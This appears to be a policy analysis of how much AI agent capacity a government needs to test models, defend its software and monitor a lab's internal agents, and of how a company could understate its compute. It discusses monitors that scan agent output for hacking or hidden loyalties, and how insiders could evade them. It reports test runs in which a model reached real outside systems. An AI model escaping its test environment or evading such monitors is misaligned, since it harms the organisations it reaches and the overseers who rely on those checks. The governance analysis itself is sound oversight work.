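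**Testing a model.** Anthropic's own testing gives an idea of the upper end. In the summer of 2026 the company reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its cybersecurity tests, according to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*. At AISI's average of about $10 per run, that many runs would cost $1.4 million, or about seven agent-years. Finishing them within a month would take about 86 agents. Some of the longest tests cost far more than $10, but a capacity of 100 agents would let a testing office thoroughly test one model at a time.

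Suppose a government agency is responsible for 10,000 programs and has AI agents search each one for flaws four times a year, because both the software and the models keep changing. Each search takes 200 agent-hours.

10,000 programs × 200 hours × 4 = 8 million agent-hours a year

8,000,000 ÷ 8,760 hours in a year = about 900 agents, at a cost of about $180 million

The number of programs and the hours are guesses, and either could be several times too low. If each search found one serious flaw, and each flaw took one person a day to confirm and repair, the agency would also need about 180 people to handle the 40,000 flaws found each year.

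**Checking the company's own use.** An agency, or an auditor working with it, would read what the company's agents write and look for signs of hacking, hidden loyalties or secret projects. What an agent writes in an hour costs $22.50 at Mythos Preview's output price, and another copy of the model could read it for $4.50 at the input price. Reading everything that 30,000 agents write would cost about $1.2 billion a year, as much as running 6,000 agents.

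A cheaper model could read everything first and pass on the suspicious parts. If it cost a tenth as much and passed on 1% of the text, the total would fall to about $130 million, roughly the cost of 700 agents. This estimate covers only what the agents write. Coding agents take in much more new text than they produce, and a checker that also read that text would need far more capacity.

**Reproducing the company's research.** Anthropic spent about $6.5 billion on training, research and internal use in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of $26 billion a year. A government would have to spend about as much to repeat all of it, and would also need the company's data and researchers. Repeating a hundredth of the experiments might cost $260 million. This would help check whether the company reports its results honestly. But most of the money would go to training rather than inference, so an inference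 guarantee would not cover it.

| Task | Rough size | Yearly cost | What the size depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing a model | 100 agents | $20 million | Number and length of tests |
| Searching government software | 900 agents | $180 million | Amount of government software |
| Checking the company's agents | 700 to 6,000 agents | $130 million to $1.2 billion | Number of company agents |
| Reproducing all research | The company's whole research compute | $26 billion | The company's research spending |

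Without the research, and with the method of checking that takes less compute, the tasks need about 1,700 agents, or about 6% of the 30,000 on Anthropic's main internal platform. Those 30,000 agents probably use between 1% and 15% of the company's compute, so 1,700 would use less than 1%.

### Whether a government has to match the company

These sizes suggest that a government can do most of what it needs with far less capacity than the company has. It also has powers that no number of agents can give a company. It can demand documents, question employees under oath and order a company to stop, as the June suspension showed. A checker backed by those powers only has to find enough evidence, early enough, for someone to act, rather than do more work than the insiders.

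Finding the evidence may be hard, though, because a few harmful actions can be hidden among many harmless ones. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs for cases in which a model had reached real computer systems outside the test, and found three. A checker who read a random 1% of the runs would have had about a 3% chance of finding at least one of these cases, and would have had to read more than half the runs for a 90% chance. Targeted searches do better, since a checker can look first at the runs that connected to outside networks. But insiders who know what the checker looks for can avoid doing it.

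The targets of an attack may not notice it either. SC Media reports that two of the organisations affected by Anthropic's test runs did not know about the activity until Anthropic told them. Those were accidents, and insiders trying to hide would presumably be harder to detect.

Speed is also a problem. If insiders ran 30,000 agents on one program for a day, they would use 720,000 agent-hours, 3,600 times what the agency in the example spends on each search. Because returns diminish, they wouldn't find 3,600 times as many flaws, but they might need only one. An agency with 900 agents could not match that effort, although standby capacity would let it add agents quickly once it knew about the attack.

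The gap matters most in AI research. If the company's agents make its next models much better within months, the agency may keep its legal powers while its officials no longer understand what they are regulating. A small checker could still read the company's reports and test its new models, but its findings might come too late to act on.

On balance, a government does not need to match the company for testing, routine defence or most checking. It can't realistically match the company's research, and trying to would cost more than any agency's AI budget. If the government is worried about a race in research, rules that slow the company down are more promising than trying to keep up. The case is weakest on checking, where the right amount depends on how many agents the company runs and how well the insiders hide.

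### Fixed and indexed floors

A capacity floor, or guaranteed minimum of capacity, can be a fixed amount or a share of the company's own use. If the company's use grows quickly, so does the difference between the two. The table compares a fixed floor of 1,500 agents with an indexed floor of 5% of Anthropic's internal use. It assumes that this use doubles every six months, which is a little faster than Anthropic's spending on compute grew between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026.

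| Months from now | Company's agents | Fixed floor as a share | Indexed floor in agents | Yearly cost of indexed floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 5% | 1,500 | $296 million |
| 6 | 60,000 | 2.5% | 3,000 | $591 million |
| 12 | 120,000 | 1.25% | 6,000 | $1.2 billion |
| 24 | 480,000 | 0.3% | 24,000 | $4.7 billion |

A fixed floor has practical advantages. The agency can budget for it, the company can plan for it, and both can check it by counting the tokens delivered. The agents also improve with each new model, so 1,500 of them can do more each year even as their share shrinks, although the insiders' agents improve just as fast.

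An indexed floor keeps the ratio constant, but its cost could double every six months unless prices fall, and Congress sets budgets once a year at best. The floor also needs frequent updates, because if the company recalculated it only once a year, the agency's 5% would shrink to 1.25% before each correction. A company that agrees to provide a constant share can be surprised by how much it owes, since, as Gan points out, the amount grows with the total stock of compute.

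The four tasks are a reason to combine a fixed floor with an indexed one. A fixed floor of about 1,000 agents would suit testing and searching, because the amount of government software doesn't depend on how many agents a company runs. The amount of checking does depend on that number, so the floor for checking could be indexed at about 2.3% of the company's agents, or 700 agents at first. After a year of growth at this rate, the total would be about 3,800 agents, compared with 6,800 if the whole floor were indexed.

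The agency also has to choose what the index measures. A share of internal inference closely tracks the compute used by the insiders' agents, but it depends on how the company labels its work. A share of all the company's compute is much harder to dispute, because an auditor mainly has to count chips. However, the guaranteed capacity would not rise if insiders stopped a training run and used the chips for more agents, the situation a counterweight is meant for.

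### Measuring a company's own use

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 measurements of how far AI has taken over AI research. One of them, the distribution of compute usage, is almost exactly what an indexed floor requires. It counts the arithmetic operations that a company spends on each kind of work:

- the stages of training
- evaluation
- experiments
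- internal inference, such as coding and research agents
- serving outside users

The measurement is meant to show whether AI is automating the company's research. If internal inference grows faster than inference for customers, AI is probably doing more of that research. If both grow at the same rate, the company may simply be getting bigger.

Chan and colleagues consider data on compute use fairly easy to collect, since companies already track their compute closely to control costs. Sorting that use by type of work is harder. They suggest that one program could label the jobs submitted to a company's computers and another the logs of its agents. They also warn that companies organise research differently, so the same category may mean different things at each. One company's 5% might therefore include work that another leaves out.

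Companies regard these figures as very sensitive because they reveal how much compute a company has and how well it uses it. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend that governments set up confidential reporting, perhaps publishing only industry-wide totals. An indexed floor would need each company's own figure, not just the total. ARI (2026), an advocacy group for AI regulation, wants the federal government to be able to see the models that companies use internally and how much of their research AI does. That information would help in designing a guarantee, but it would not provide any capacity.

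*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives the most detailed plan for keeping such records. The company would log the type of chip and the hours used for every job. For agents, it would also log the model, the number of tokens, the user, and any research jobs the agent started. It would then convert hours on different chips into a common unit, classify the work, and publish the result, perhaps every two weeks.

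Their purpose is to slow AI research, which affects what they count. The example disclosure separates research that makes AI more capable from research that doesn't, but it does not list internal inference separately. Their definition of internal inference also includes the attempts a model generates during reinforcement learning, which an index of insiders' agents should leave out. The data the index needs would be in the logs but not in the published summary.

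### How a company could lower the count

The simplest way to shrink the guarantee is to relabel the work. If Anthropic counted 18,000 of its 30,000 agents as part of evaluation, a 5% floor would fall from 1,500 agents to 600. Some of this relabeling would be honest, because a company can train its next model on records of an agent's ordinary work, and the same tokens can then reasonably count as internal inference or as training.

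A company could also move the work elsewhere, by renting computers that its records don't cover or by having an outside firm run the agents and send back the results. The AI Futures Project raises a version of this problem for its own proposals. An outside customer could use the company's model to generate training data and give the data back to the company, which would record the inference as a sale. The project suggests that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on their customers' data. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, adds that a company might use a competitor's model for its research, which would not appear in the company's own inference.

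Lifland explains that an auditor therefore has to check that the computers it can see are doing what the company claims, and make sure that there are no hidden ones. Bills for electricity, chips and rented data centres would help the auditor find hidden computers, since large amounts of compute are expensive and leave financial records.

How much auditors could learn depends on their access. AP's *The problem with slowing down AI* describes a plan by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops. Anthropic has committed to this on its own, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would follow. These evaluators could compare the job logs with what researchers say they are doing, and ask why an evaluation needed 18,000 agents. But their stated task is to monitor safety practices, so they might not have the authority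 to audit compute.

In Dean and Larsen's plan, the company keeps a transcript of an agent's work unless a zero-data-retention rule requires it to delete the text. For work under that rule, even an auditor with good access would see only how many tokens the agent used, not what it did. Insiders could put their most sensitive projects under the rule.

Dean and Larsen think their basic method would fail against a company determined to cheat. With extra measures, they believe auditors could keep the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, it may be accurate enough to slow AI research, which uses most of the compute. But it would be too inaccurate for an index of internal agents, which may use only a few percent. An agency that wanted such an index would need a separate, closer audit of the platforms on which staff run agents.

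Penalties for false reports may be as effective as technical checks. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish the figures in a form where false statements are punishable, such as a financial disclosure. Executives who could face lawsuits would have a reason to check the numbers themselves. Penalties would do less to stop a small group of insiders who hide their work from management.

### Minimum shares for customers

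The AI Futures Project would require each leading company to use a minimum share of its compute, for example 70%, to serve outside customers. Another 25% might go to safety research whose code and results the company must publish. That would leave only 5% for making the models more capable.

Publishing the research is a way to avoid arguments about what counts as safety research, because a company that used the 25% to improve its models would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors. The proposal is to start with a much smaller safety share, around 5%, and raise it if the rule seems to work. It also predicts that some of the safety research would improve the models anyway, by about as much as another 5% of compute would.

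This would be an enormous change. Customers, including free users, accounted for at most 34% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026, so their share would have to more than double. If all of the remaining 66% went to capability research, and the pace of research followed Gan's square-root rule, the effect would be

√(5% ÷ 66%) = 0.28 of the previous pace

or about 0.39 if the safety research contributes as much as the authors expect. In a later version of their plan, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that a 15% cap on capability research from January 2027 would delay a rapid, self-reinforcing acceleration of AI progress by about a year. IFP prefers a conditional approach, in which incentives would shift compute and staff towards inference or safety only after automated research crossed a defined level of risk.

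A minimum share for customers would help an agency indirectly. The company would have far more inference to sell and might have to lower its prices to find enough buyers. The government's 1,700 agents would take up only a small part of the 70%. The insiders would also have less compute for research, so the agency would have less to keep up with.

A minimum share would not replace a guarantee, however. The company could meet the 70% minimum by serving an older model to millions of ordinary users while keeping the newest one for its staff. The agency would have no special priority when demand from those users was high. The 5% left for the company's own work could still support many agents, since Anthropic's 30,000 may need less than that. A minimum share limits the insiders' research much more than it limits their use of agents for other purposes.

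### Capacity in the hands of the executive

The strongest objection to a large guarantee is that the government could misuse it. Forethought argues that coup leaders could come from the government as well as from the companies. Capacity adds more to this danger than access does, because one slow copy of a model can give a president advice, while thousands of agents could do the work of many officials.

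Even the floor of 1,700 agents could do a lot of harm. If an agent took an hour to compile a file on one person from government records and commercial data, 1,700 agents could compile about 15 million files in a year, at $22.50 each. 30,000 agents could compile about 263 million, close to the adult population of the United States. A government that matched the company to protect the public from insiders could therefore watch nearly every adult.

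Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* explains why the usual checks may fail. Much of the relevant work is secret. Companies can't easily police it, since government contracts often require them to keep no data. Legislatures often lack access and technical staff. The article cites South Korea in 2024, where military commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis. AI agents that simply follow instructions would remove that protection.

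One reply is Forethought's proposal that the law require comprehensive logs of government AI use and treat them as federal records. Software would flag suspicious activity to an oversight body, such as a congressional committee or a court that handles secret surveillance cases. The agency should not hold the only copy of the logs, since officials who abused the system could delete it. Logging also conflicts with the rule that companies keep no data. A reasonable compromise would be for the company to delete the text and an oversight body to keep an encrypted copy.

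Logs are of little use if nobody can read them, which is a reason to give other institutions part of the capacity. Forethought wants legislatures and courts to use more AI themselves, and wants the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, to be better able to examine AI in national security. The estimate above of the compute needed to read logs gives a rough size for their share. If executive agencies ran 1,400 agents, overseers would need the equivalent of about 280 more to read everything those agents wrote. The floor of 1,700 would cover both, with about a sixth going to the overseers. The company should supply that sixth directly to them, because a president could otherwise cut it off.

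Limits on use would reduce the danger further. A statute could restrict the guaranteed capacity to testing, defending government systems and checking companies, and require a second branch of government to approve any other use. Forethought also supports training government AI to follow the law and not just instructions, though it admits that people must still decide which laws the AI should apply and how it should judge doubtful cases. It suggests adding such rules to the annual defence and intelligence bills, because Congress has to pass them. The rules would be weaker in company contracts, as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon showed.

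The AI Futures Project argues that a rule based on compute shares is harder to abuse than one based on an official's judgement of risk, because it applies equally to every company and violations are easy to recognise. A numerical floor has the same advantage over a power to demand "adequate" capacity, which a president could use to punish a company he disliked. The law could also set a ceiling for the executive, and it could include an expiry date so that Congress has to renew the arrangement as the models improve.

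None of this would reliably restrain a government that controlled both the model and the computers. Ansari found that 15 of the 20 ways of governing AI models while they run have a commercial technical basis today, but that none is adequate against a highly capable state that operates the model itself. An intelligence agency with the weights on its own computers would be such an operator. If the model stays on the company's computers, the company can at least see a sudden increase in use, refuse an illegal request or tell a court. An agency could become independent of company insiders only by removing some of this protection for the public.
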